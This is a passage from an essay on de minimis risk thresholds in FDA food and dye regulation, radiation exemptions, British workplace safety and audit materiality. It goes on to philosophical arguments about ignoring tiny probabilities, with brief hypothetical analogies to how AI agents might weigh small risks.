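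The FDA has a similar rule for substances that seep into food from packaging. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Food Additives* (1977), as it stood in June 2026, a substance can be exempt from regulation as an additive if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. For someone who consumes three kilograms of food and drink a day, that is 1.5 micrograms a day. The exemption does not cover known carcinogens or substances whose structure gives reason to suspect they cause cancer.

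These thresholds save work because a company can estimate how much of a substance people will swallow without first running a two-year feeding study in rats. An AI agent might handle effects it has not studied in a similar way, by grouping possible actions by type, such as reading or deleting a file, and applying a stricter cutoff to the types that have done serious harm before.

### Two dyes and an absolute ban

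In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to consumers at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The law on colour additives has its own Delaney Clause, which forbade the approval, but the agency claimed the power to exempt risks that were "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It proposed one in a million as the general limit for such exemptions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in court.

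In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit judges agreed that the risks from two dyes were trivial. The riskier dye carried a lifetime risk of one in nine million. The judges noted that a person would run a higher risk, one in a million, by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation.

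The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". The clause required the agency to reject any dye found to cause cancer in people or animals, while the neighbouring provision on other hazards required it to consider exposure and cumulative effects. Congress had heard scientists propose letting the agency allow minute amounts of carcinogens, and had rejected the idea. Some legislators saw little value in dyes, so an overly strict ban would have seemed a small loss to them.

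The judges recognised that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million risk could legally switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way and carried a one-in-10-million risk. The court suspected that nobody had pointed this out to Congress, but left it to Congress to change the law.

The FDA could not defend its exemption as a way to save effort either. It had already tested the dyes on animals and commissioned a detailed risk assessment, so the exemption had required extra work. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's terms, the agency had accepted the risk rather than ignored it.

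The United States had about 240 million people in 1987. If all of them had faced the panel's worst-case risk from each dye, the orange dye would have caused about 0.01 cancers over their lifetimes and the red dye about 27. Both risks would have counted as negligible under the FDA's cutoff.

The Department of Justice (1995) was similarly literal about another exemption. The law permits carcinogenic drugs in farm animals if "no residue" remains in the food, and the FDA had interpreted this to allow residues too small to pose a significant risk. The department concluded that the agency could not say there was no residue when a test had found one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), in force in August 2026, the drug's maker must supply a test that can detect the residue at the concentration corresponding to the one-in-a-million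 risk level, and the FDA requires that the test find none.

Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, but the clause still covers food and colour additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food and oral medicines. The dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that, according to the agency, does not occur in people, but the clause's ban is absolute and makes no exception for such cases.

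### Ten microsieverts a year

Radiation regulators have tried harder than most to allow for repeated exposure. They measure doses in sieverts, a unit that accounts for how much harm different types of radiation do. The average person receives about 2,400 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year from natural sources.

In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency explained how to decide which uses of radioactive material could be exempt from regulation. It began with the annual risk of death that most writers on the subject considered trivial, between one in 10 million and one in a million. Assuming a one-in-100 risk of death per sievert, the agency calculated that these risks corresponded to doses of 10 to 100 microsieverts a year. It also compared the doses with natural radiation and concluded that a few tens of microsieverts a year would be trivial for one person.

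But the same person might own a smoke detector containing a little radioactive material, wear a luminous watch and use a pan made of recycled metal. To leave room for several sources, the agency limited each exempt practice to about 10 microsieverts per person a year. A practice is a whole type of activity, such as the sale and use of smoke detectors, so a manufacturer does not get a separate allowance for every detector.

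A second condition concerned the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses everyone would receive from one year of the practice. The practice could be exempt if this was no more than about one person-sievert, the total when 100,000 people receive 10 microsieverts each or a million people receive one each. Above that level, the regulator had to show that exemption was still the best option.

The collective limit capped the total dose from each practice, but not from all practices together. The agency's revised standards of 2014 kept the 10 microsieverts for individuals but dropped the collective limit. Radiation experts disagree about adding up tiny doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection advised in 2007 against predicting cancer deaths by multiplying trivial doses by huge populations, because the risk at such doses is too uncertain. This uncertainty is a good reason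 to distrust a precise death count, but it does not show that there are no deaths.

At the commonly used estimate of a 5% risk of death per sievert, a dose of 10 microsieverts a year for 70 years carries a lifetime risk of about 35 in a million, far above the FDA's level for food additives. Whipple's *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* (1986) explains that regulators proposed higher levels for radiation because people encounter far fewer sources of radiation than food additives, so fewer small risks add up.

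Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 "below regulatory concern" policy, an exempt practice could normally expose a person to up to 100 microsieverts a year. For practices that would spread radioactive material widely, such as its use in consumer products, the commission set an interim limit of 10 microsieverts a year, because the same person might be exposed to many such practices. It also set a collective limit of 10 person-sieverts a year for each practice.

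State governments and environmental groups fiercely opposed the policy because they feared that radioactive waste would end up in ordinary rubbish dumps. The commission suspended it in 1991, and Congress revoked it in 1992. Opponents had some grounds for concern about the general limit, because 100 microsieverts a year over a lifetime carries a risk of about 350 in a million at the same 5% estimate.

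Whipple had warned that a formal *de minimis* policy might seem to legitimise risks that regulators had tolerated only for practical reasons. He suggested that officials describe such risks as too low a priority to regulate, because calling them acceptable raises the question of who has accepted them. The name "below regulatory concern" nearly followed this advice, but the policy still failed.

### Britain's three zones

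Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, uses two boundaries. It regards an annual risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year, for either group, as "broadly acceptable". Between these boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the people who create it have made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

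The lower boundary of one in a million a year is less strict than the FDA's level of one in a million over a lifetime. Over 70 years, the annual risk adds up to about 70 in a million, or 70 times the FDA's level.

The legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies to risks below the boundary. The regulator normally spends its time on larger risks, but a company that knows of a cheap improvement should make it. The same would be true of the booking assistant's designers once they had noticed the needless message.

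### Can anyone justify the number?

Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss four definitions of negligible risk that Martin Peterson distinguished in 2002. The simplest is a fixed figure. Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% higher. The same objection applies to speed limits and voting ages, which people accept because they need a line somewhere. It is harder to explain why the line should be 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100 million. The FDA moved from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million by balancing public health against the burden of the stricter level.

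Others have proposed ignoring any man-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But natural risks can be serious. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses, causes lung cancer. Some man-made risks also have no natural counterpart. And a man-made risk adds to the natural one, so when the two are equal, the person exposed faces twice the risk.

A third proposal is to ignore risks whose effects science cannot detect. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, shows what is wrong with this by imagining three substances, with 1,000 people exposed to each:

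- Substance A gives five people a rare liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify all five victims.
- Substance B raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Researchers can notice the increase, but cannot tell which five patients the substance harmed.
- Substance C raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, and the increase is lost in random variation.

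Each substance adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's risk and causes five extra cancers. The substances differ only in how common the disease already was. Hansson is a little optimistic about detecting the effect of substance B, since chance alone would produce 15 or more leukaemia cases in such a group about one time in twelve. In a group of 5,000, the increase would be unmistakable for B but still easy to miss for C. This strengthens his argument, because detectability then also depends on the size of the study.

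Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of human populations can reliably detect a risk only if it raises the existing rate of a disease by about 10%. For a disease that already affects one person in ten, an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100 may therefore go unnoticed. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the de minimis levels usually proposed. If 10 million people were exposed to substance C, it would cause 50,000 cancers, and researchers might not detect the increase. A developer who sees no change in users' complaints or working hours after releasing an AI agent has the same difficulty ruling out harm.

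Peterson prefers a vague limit. He thinks some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, but no sharp line divides them, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. This would explain why experts have argued for so long about one in a million. He thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, though Lundgren and Stefánsson object that even this depends on how many people face it. A vague limit is also hard to write into a program, which has to do something in borderline cases. Britain's middle zone offers a practical answer, because it requires people to weigh the costs of reducing a risk that is neither clearly negligible nor clearly unacceptable.

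### Hundreds of negligible chemicals

Regulators usually assess one chemical at a time. Whipple pointed out in 1986 that if drinking water contained hundreds of chemicals, people would take little comfort from learning that none of them posed a cancer risk above one in 10 million a year. With 300 chemicals at that level, the combined risk would be about 3 in 100,000 a year, or about 2 in 1,000 over 70 years. That is twice the level at which OSHA regulates workplace carcinogens.

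Whipple worried less about one chemical reaching a person by several routes, such as air, water and food, than about a person being exposed to many chemicals. One or two routes usually account for most of the exposure to a chemical, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the exposure from the largest route. The number of chemicals has no such limit, and he thought risk managers had given too little attention to adding up their risks.

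American food law adds some small risks together. The FDA treats additives with similar effects on the body as a class, and assumes that their toxic effects add up unless evidence shows otherwise. Where inspectors can measure each residue separately, they express it as a percentage of its own limit, and the percentages must not total more than 100. A food with one residue at 60% of its limit and a related one at 55% therefore fails, although it would pass with either residue alone.

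This method does not combine additives that harm the body in different ways, even if they increase the same person's chance of an early death. The packaging exemption applies its threshold of 0.5 parts per billion separately to each use of each substance and sets no combined limit, so a single meal can contain many substances that each fall below the threshold.

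## How do auditors decide that an error is too small to correct?

Food regulators mostly check each residue against its own limit, but auditors have to add small errors together. An auditor is an independent accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors and lenders can rely on them. A large company records millions of transactions and gets some of them wrong, and correcting every mistake would cost more than it was worth. The auditor therefore seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no *material* error, whether from one big mistake or many small ones.

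### What would a reasonable investor care about?

An error is material if its size or nature makes it likely to matter to a reasonable reader of the accounts. The American legal test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and TSC then asked its shareholders to approve the sale of all its assets to National. One shareholder, Northway, sued because the document sent to shareholders left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

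A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court found this test too easy to satisfy and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must carry real weight in the decision, but it need not change the vote. The Court feared that if the threshold were too low, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". OpenAI has a similar worry about users who receive too many approval requests.

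In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to replace this test with a statistical one. A drug manufacturer had argued that reports of harm from its product were immaterial to investors unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the Court kept the standard of what a reasonable investor would want to know. Hansson objects to ignoring undetectable cancers for a similar reason, which is that an effect can matter before statistics can confirm it.

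Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which also define materiality by its effect on readers' decisions. Under *International Standard on Auditing 320: Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit*, the auditor considers the needs of readers as a group and disregards an error's possible effect on particular individuals, whose needs vary widely. By contrast, the EPA calculates a factory's cancer risk for the most exposed person.

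### Why 5% is only a starting point

By a common rule of thumb, an error is immaterial if it is less than 5% of profit. ISA 320 gives 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible threshold for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation. Auditors may choose a higher or lower percentage. For a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $100 million, the 5% threshold is $5 million.

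By the late 1990s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was concerned that managers were using such rules to hide errors. In response, its staff issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which describes a hypothetical company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. The managers and the auditor leave the errors uncorrected because 4% is below the 5% threshold.

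The staff accepted the percentage as a first step, since a smaller error is usually less important. But they wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin, which is the staff's interpretation and not a formal rule of the Commission, lists nine circumstances that may make a small error material. Most of them do not depend on the error's share of profit.

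Several concern errors that move a figure past an important threshold. In the staff's example, earnings are overstated by two cents a share, or 4%, which implies that the company earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had forecast 51 cents, the error would make the company appear to beat a forecast it had missed. An error can also change a loss into a profit. A company with $1 billion in revenue and a true loss of $400,000 would report a profit if it overstated its earnings by just $500,000. Other errors can make a company appear to meet the terms of its loans or a regulator's requirements, or trigger its managers' bonuses.

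An error may also hide a change in a trend. If profit has stopped growing, overstating it by 2% can make it appear to be still growing. An error in a small division matters more if managers have told investors that the company's future depends on that division. A false entry that conceals a $10,000 payment is not negligible if the payment was a bribe, even at a billion-dollar company.

The remaining circumstance is how precisely accountants can measure the item. They can add up unpaid supplier bills almost exactly, but they can only estimate what a pending lawsuit will cost. An error that would be trivial in the lawsuit estimate may therefore be material in the supplier bills.

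### Can errors cancel out?

SEC staff expect managers and auditors to assess each error separately and then add up all the errors that affect each total or subtotal in the accounts. Several errors can be material together even if none is material alone.

Adding errors together can also hide them, because one error may offset another. The staff limit such offsetting. Suppose a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $20 million. Its profit is correct, but if $20 million is a material amount of revenue, the accounts still mislead readers about how much the company sells.

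The staff also urge care when offsetting an exact figure against an estimate. If a company has certainly understated its supplier bills by $1 million and has perhaps overestimated the cost of a lawsuit by the same amount, the errors may not cancel. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), permits some offsetting within a single account in its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2016), but the auditor must first consider whether the account may contain further undetected errors.

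Some errors have no dollar value. A company might, for example, describe its accounting policies inaccurately or omit the reason for a large loss. The auditor cannot add these errors up, but must still consider whether several of them together would mislead readers about the same subject.

### Small errors made on purpose

Managers sometimes adjust profits deliberately and keep each adjustment below the usual threshold. SEC staff reject this practice for two reasons.

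A deliberate misstatement is evidence that the amount matters, because managers who choose to raise reported profit by 4% presumably expect investors to notice the difference. Investors would also want to know if managers felt free to move every profit figure up or down within a margin they chose themselves.

American companies must also keep accurate records "in reasonable detail". This means enough detail to satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs, whether or not the amounts are material. A deliberate false entry can therefore break the law even if no investor would care about the amount. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must make sure the company's audit committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

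The duty is much less strict about honest mistakes. Insignificant errors from routine processes do not normally breach it, and companies need not spend heavily to correct small ones. The staff quote Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, who said in 1981 that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". But if the correction is cheap and quick, the company seldom has a good reason not to make it.

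The staff also reject industry habit as a defence. An industry may adopt an incorrect method when it has few transactions of some type, and keep the method after the number has grown. A booking assistant's needless message could remain for the same reason, if its designers noticed it when the program handled ten bookings a day and never reconsidered it when the program handled a million.

### How managers argue past 5%

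The SEC warned that errors below 5% could be material, but *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) found that companies often argue that errors well above 5% are not. When a company corrects an old error that it considers immaterial, the SEC sometimes asks it to explain why. The paper examined 108 such exchanges about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The food company Sara Lee, for example, sent a 13-page reply calling its errors immaterial, although they exceeded 5% of profit in several periods.

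In the 76 cases where managers compared the error with earnings, the median error reached 23.7% of earnings in its worst period, and three-quarters of the errors reached at least 7.9%. Large errors are overrepresented in this sample, because the SEC asked companies to explain only about 4% of the errors they had disclosed as immaterial, and it asked more often about large ones. But it accepted most of the explanations, challenging about 16% of them and explicitly disputing the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases.

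Managers often argued that profit had been unusually low in that period. This can be a good argument. If a company normally earns $100 million but earns $2 million in a bad year, an error of $1 million is 50% of that year's profit but only 1% of a normal year's. ISA 320 allows an auditor to base materiality on a normal year's profit in such cases.

Acito and colleagues checked 69 periods for which managers had made this argument. In 12 of them (17%), the supposedly low figure was at least as high as the company's average over the previous three years, and the company was not close to breaking even. When they compared each period with those just before and after it, the number of doubtful claims rose to 18 (26%). The SEC had not challenged any of them.

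Managers were otherwise fairly open. They did not tend to omit the worst periods from their explanations. In about 40% of the explanations, they conceded that at least one of the SEC's nine circumstances applied but still concluded that the error was immaterial. Bulletin 99 left them some discretion, because it covers when a small error may be material but not when a large one may be immaterial.

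A percentage threshold also depends on the figure it is applied to. In its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), the FRC found that auditors of Britain's 350 largest listed companies used adjusted profit more often than the profit in the accounts. Suppose a company earns $100 million after writing off $40 million of failed investments. If the auditor treats the write-off as exceptional and adds it back, a threshold of 5% of profit rises from $5 million to $7 million. The FRC objects to adding back such losses when similar ones recur from year to year, since they are then a normal part of the business.

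### The three levels in an audit

Under the international standards, auditors use three amounts, each for a different part of their work. The table gives possible figures for a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million.

| Level | Example | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | $5 million | Judging whether the remaining errors, separately or together, could mislead readers |
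| Performance materiality | $3.5 million | Planning how much to test |
| Clearly trivial | $200,000 | Deciding which errors to leave off the list |

Performance materiality is a working limit set below materiality. An auditor who searched only for errors of $5 million or more could miss four errors of $1.5 million each, totaling $6 million. The lower limit leads the auditor to test larger samples and look into smaller discrepancies, and leaves a margin for undetected errors.

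The standards do not fix the size of this margin. According to an earlier study cited by Acito and colleagues, the manuals of large audit firms set the working limit at 50% to 90% of materiality. Auditors choose a lower figure if a company has weak controls or previous audits found many errors. Three of the firms in the FRC's review also encouraged their staff to lower it in the first year with a new client.

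Auditors list the errors their tests uncover, except those that are "clearly trivial", a much narrower category than "immaterial". Under the FRC's standard, a clearly trivial error must be of a wholly smaller order of magnitude, or of a wholly different nature, than a material error, and it must be inconsequential both alone and in combination with others. If auditors have any doubt about whether an error is clearly trivial, they list it. They also list a small false entry that hides an unlawful payment, even if it is far below $200,000.

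The list also includes estimates of errors that the auditor has not seen. If a sample covers a tenth of the company's invoices by value and contains $30,000 of errors, the auditor may estimate that all the invoices together contain $300,000 of errors.

The auditor then asks the managers to correct everything on the list, including errors that are plainly immaterial. If they refuse, the auditor has to find out why, report the uncorrected errors to the company's board, and get a written statement from the managers that they consider the errors immaterial. As the total approaches $5 million, the auditor may need to do more testing, since undetected errors could push the total over the limit.

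Before reaching a conclusion, the auditor checks the limit against the company's actual results. If profit turns out to be $60 million instead of the expected $100 million, a limit of 5% of profit falls from $5 million to $3 million, and uncorrected errors of $4 million would then exceed it.

The lowest level is the only one at which the auditor stops counting errors, so it depends on an assumption about how many such errors there are. In the table's example, 25 errors of nearly $200,000 in the same direction would total almost $5 million, yet the auditor would not have to list any of them because of its size. The auditor may set the amount at $200,000 only after judging that the company is very unlikely to have that many.

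### When the same error recurs every year

A limit on each year's error can let the total error grow for years. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that records $20 in expenses each year for money it does not owe. After five years, its balance sheet overstates what it owes by $100.

Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways. The "rollover" method counts only the part that arose in the current year, which is $20. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole error on the year-end balance sheet, which is $100. Suppose an error becomes material at $50. Under the rollover method the company never has to correct its mistake, while under the iron curtain method it must correct it in the third year, when the total reaches $60.

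The iron curtain method resembles the Ninth Circuit's approach to unpaid wages, which considers the worker's whole claim. But it does not count the error that a correction can cause in the current year's expenses. If the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, it reduces that year's expenses by $100, although only $20 of the error arose then. The fifth year's expenses are then $80 too low.

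Some companies had concluded they should leave the false debt on the balance sheet forever, because removing it would distort the profit of whichever year they chose. The SEC's staff rejected this. They require companies to measure the error by both methods and correct it if either result is material. If an $80 distortion would be material in the fifth year, the company must correct the figures for the earlier years instead, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. It can do this the next time it publishes those figures, without amending its old reports.

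The iron curtain method sometimes gives the smaller number. In the staff's other example, a company recorded $110 of this year's revenue last year and $50 of next year's revenue this year. The balance sheet error is $50, but this year's revenue is $60 too low, because it is missing $110 and includes an extra $50.

The FRC's standard is less demanding. Auditors must consider the effect of uncorrected errors from earlier years, but they may choose among several methods.

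Bulletin 108 also led companies to disclose some errors that auditors had previously let pass. *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* reports that investors reacted negatively to these disclosures. This suggests that the errors mattered more to investors than the auditors had assumed, although investors may have been reacting less to the amounts than to learning that auditors had let the errors pass.

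### Many subsidiaries, one set of accounts

Large companies usually own others, and the group publishes combined accounts. Separate teams often audit the subsidiaries, or *components*, and each may miss an error that seems unimportant where it arises. This creates what auditors call aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole.

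The current international standard on group audits, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)*, applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023. Under the British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 600 (Revised September 2022)* (2022), the group's auditor must set each component's performance materiality below the group's. The component teams must also report every error above a threshold no higher than the group's "clearly trivial" amount. Otherwise each team could discard errors that looked trivial to it, and nobody could add them up.

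Aggregation risk generally rises with the number of components that auditors test separately. The Australian standards board (AUASB) explains in its *Application and Other Explanatory Material* that the limit for each component should therefore usually be lower when the group's accounts are spread over more components. If one central office processes all the group's sales in the same way, the auditor can test them together and use the group's limit. This can also work for a group with hundreds of small subsidiaries, none of them material alone. Where testing them together doesn't work, the auditor selects some subsidiaries to examine, and may choose them unpredictably in case somebody is committing fraud.

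The component limits may add up to more than the group's limit, because it is unlikely that every component contains an undetected error as large as its limit. But the standard has no formula for how much more. The FRC found in 2017 that several audit firms gave their staff no guidance on this, and that practice varied even within a firm.

### How much can five subsidiaries share?

The accounting researcher Steven Glover and three colleagues proposed a formula in *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (Journal of Accountancy, 2008), written for the previous version of the standard. Their example is a group with a materiality of $5 million and five components of equal size. They assume that each component has a 5% chance of containing an undetected error large enough to be material for that component.

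The most cautious choice is to divide the $5 million equally among the five components, giving each a limit of $1 million. If every undetected error is about as large as the limit, the total reaches $5 million only if the auditors miss an error in all five components. The chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, so the auditors would be doing far more testing than the group needs.

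At the other extreme, the auditor gives each component almost the full $5 million. A single failure is then enough to make the group's accounts materially wrong. The chance that no component fails is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 23%.

To find a limit between these extremes, Glover and colleagues decide that the risk for the whole group should be no more than 2%. They then calculate the probability of each number of failures with the binomial distribution, the standard formula for counting successes or failures in independent trials:

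*P(k failures) = C(5, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ*

Here *C(5, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* components out of five.

| Components that fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| One | 20.4% |
| Two | 2.1% |
| Three or more | 0.12% |

The chance of no more than one failure is 97.7%, just short of the 98% they want. The chance of no more than two is 99.88%, so they set the limits so that the group can withstand two failures. Dividing five components by two failures gives a multiple of 2.5, so the component limits may add up to 2.5 × $5 million, or $12.5 million. Each of the five equal components gets a limit of $2.5 million.

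If the components differ in size, the auditor can divide the total in proportion to their revenue or to the square root of their revenue. The second method gives small components a larger share. In one example, the total is $2.5 million, and the smallest of five components earns $20 million of the group's $200 million revenue. That component gets $250,000 by the first method and about $360,000 by the second. The auditor then adjusts these amounts for risk, and no component may receive the group's full limit.

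The $12.5 million is only for planning the tests. When the teams report their results, the group's auditor adds up the known and estimated errors and compares the total with $5 million. If each of the five teams finds an error of $1.2 million, each error is less than half of its component's limit, but the total of $6 million exceeds the group's limit.

The model is less cautious than the 0.12% figure implies, because that is the chance of three or more failures, and two can be enough. A component fails only if its undetected error is at least $2.5 million, so two failures in the same direction add up to at least $5 million. The chance of two or more failures is 2.3%, slightly above the 2% that the model is meant to guarantee.

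Glover and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out undetected errors below the component limits, even though five such errors of $1.2 million each would again add up to $6 million. They rely on the group's own controls and on communication between the audit teams to make this unlikely.

The binomial formula also assumes that components fail independently. Glover and colleagues acknowledge that errors may instead be systematic, as when five subsidiaries use the same faulty accounting software, in which case several failures at once may be much more likely than the formula predicts.

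## Is it rational to leave very small probabilities out of a decision?

Glover and colleagues leave out the small chance that three or more of a group's five components fail, and health regulators leave out cancer risks below one in a million. Both omissions violate expected utility theory, which counts every possible outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational person might also leave out small probabilities or whether doing so is only a convenient shortcut.

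### Short drives and absurd threats

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith imagines noticing while he cooks that he is missing an ingredient. Before driving to the shops, he might consider how long the trip will take and whether they are open. He probably wouldn't consider that he might kill someone on the way, although he knows it is possible.

This example proves little by itself, because someone who weighed the risk would usually make the same choice. If the drive has a one-in-50-million chance of causing a death, and the driver values preventing a death at $10 million, the risk costs 20 cents. Ignoring it saves effort and hardly ever changes the decision.

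In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, ignoring the risk does change the decision. In Smith's version, a stranger demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people if he refuses. Smith doesn't believe the threat, but he can't rule it out. If the chance that it is real is one in a billion, and four billion people would die, then the expected number of deaths from keeping the wallet is four. Even if the probability is lower, a large enough harm can offset the difference, for example if all the people who would never be born are also counted. An expected utility maximiser should therefore hand over the wallet.

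In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He draws on the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Someone who maximised them would therefore pay everything they own to play once, and would almost certainly end up poor. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, trace the proposal to ignore such small probabilities to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote about three centuries ago.

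Defenders of expected utility can reply that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, so that the mugger eventually runs out of worse threats. Beckstead and Thomas show what this costs. Suppose that 10 billion people suffering for a year is already very close to the limit, and consider two options that depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 billion people suffer for a year | one person has one enjoyable day |
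| Option B | 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year | one person has two enjoyable days |

With such a limit, option B is better because the additional suffering counts for almost nothing, so the extra enjoyable day outweighs it. A limit on badness can lead to terrible choices even when the probabilities are 50%, which is a reason to consider a cutoff on probability instead.

Smith has another argument for a cutoff. Many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache, yet they would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for one friend. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can justify the refusal only by treating a death as infinitely bad. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the theory would also forbid the drive, which carries a small chance of a fatal crash. A cutoff permits the drive by letting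 the driver ignore that chance. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that enough headaches could outweigh a life.

### Delete, rescale, average

The simplest theory with a cutoff is what Smith calls *de minimis* expected utility theory. The agent chooses a probability *t*, such as 1 in 100,000, and deletes every outcome of an act that is less probable than *t*. It then divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and takes the average as usual:

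*DEU(act) = (p₁u₁ + … + pₖuₖ) / (p₁ + … + pₖ)*

Here the outcomes numbered 1 to *k* are those with a probability of at least *t*.

The cheaper hotel in the earlier example saves the user $10 but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $20 million loss, so its ordinary expected value is $10 − $20, or −$10. If the booking assistant ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, it leaves out the loss. It then rescales the remaining outcome's probability from 0.999999 to 1, values the hotel at $10, and books it.

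Smith treats the cutoff *t* as an input that people can adjust until the results fit their firmest judgments. Anyone who is sure it is rational to keep the wallet must set *t* above the probability that the stranger's threat is real. The theory permits people to ignore outcomes with probabilities below *t* but does not require them to.

An agent that ignores outcomes below a probability cutoff also ignores the differences between them. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists this among the objections to excluding unlikely states of the world. Below the cutoff, the agent is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same probability. It will also refuse any bet on an excluded event, however good the terms. For example, if the chance of a fire is below the cutoff, the agent won't pay a cent for fire insurance.

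### Blue asbestos and brown asbestos

A cutoff on probability can give different answers depending on how someone lists the outcomes. Smith calls this the disjunction problem.

Suppose someone ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000, and he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If he lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and may drill. If he lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000, so he has to count it and may have to leave the wall alone. His decision can therefore depend on how he lists the outcomes, even though the risk is the same. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer either way because it adds together the expected harm from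 each type.

Always using the most detailed description would not work. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete dust, and if he distinguished every possible quantity and mixture, he would have millions of outcomes, each less probable than 1 in 15,000. He would then delete all of them and have nothing left to average, so the formula would have him divide by zero.

Some philosophers propose ignoring an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome of the same act. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to include in the average. But if an agent divides the possibilities into millions of roughly equally probable outcomes, none is much less probable than the others, so the agent ignores nothing and maximizes expected utility as usual.

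The problem is serious for AI agents because they may write their own lists of what could go wrong. A more thorough agent would split the same risk into more specific outcomes, each less probable, and so might ignore more of it.

### The death lottery

Smith's other objection is a counterexample. Someone draws a ticket at random from a barrel that holds one marked ticket and a great many blank ones. If the marked ticket is drawn, an innocent person is put to death. With enough blank tickets, the probability of death falls below any cutoff, so under a de minimis rule the organiser may ignore it. Smith finds this deeply objectionable however many tickets there are.

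He would drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, but he wouldn't hold a death lottery to get them, even if the drive were more likely to kill someone. The formula cannot reproduce this preference. If both risks are below the cutoff and the lottery provides slightly cheaper painkillers, the lottery scores higher. If the lottery is also less likely than the drive to kill someone, it has higher ordinary expected utility too.

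The lottery example may be more about wronging people than about small probabilities. The organiser plans for someone to die, while the driver tries to avoid killing anyone. A rule against deliberately exposing people to death would rule out the lottery without changing how anyone calculates risk, much as the rule in *Loretto* forbids even the smallest permanent occupation of land without compensation. The asbestos case is more damaging because it involves no wrongdoing, only a difference in how a list is written.

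### Limiting the combined probability

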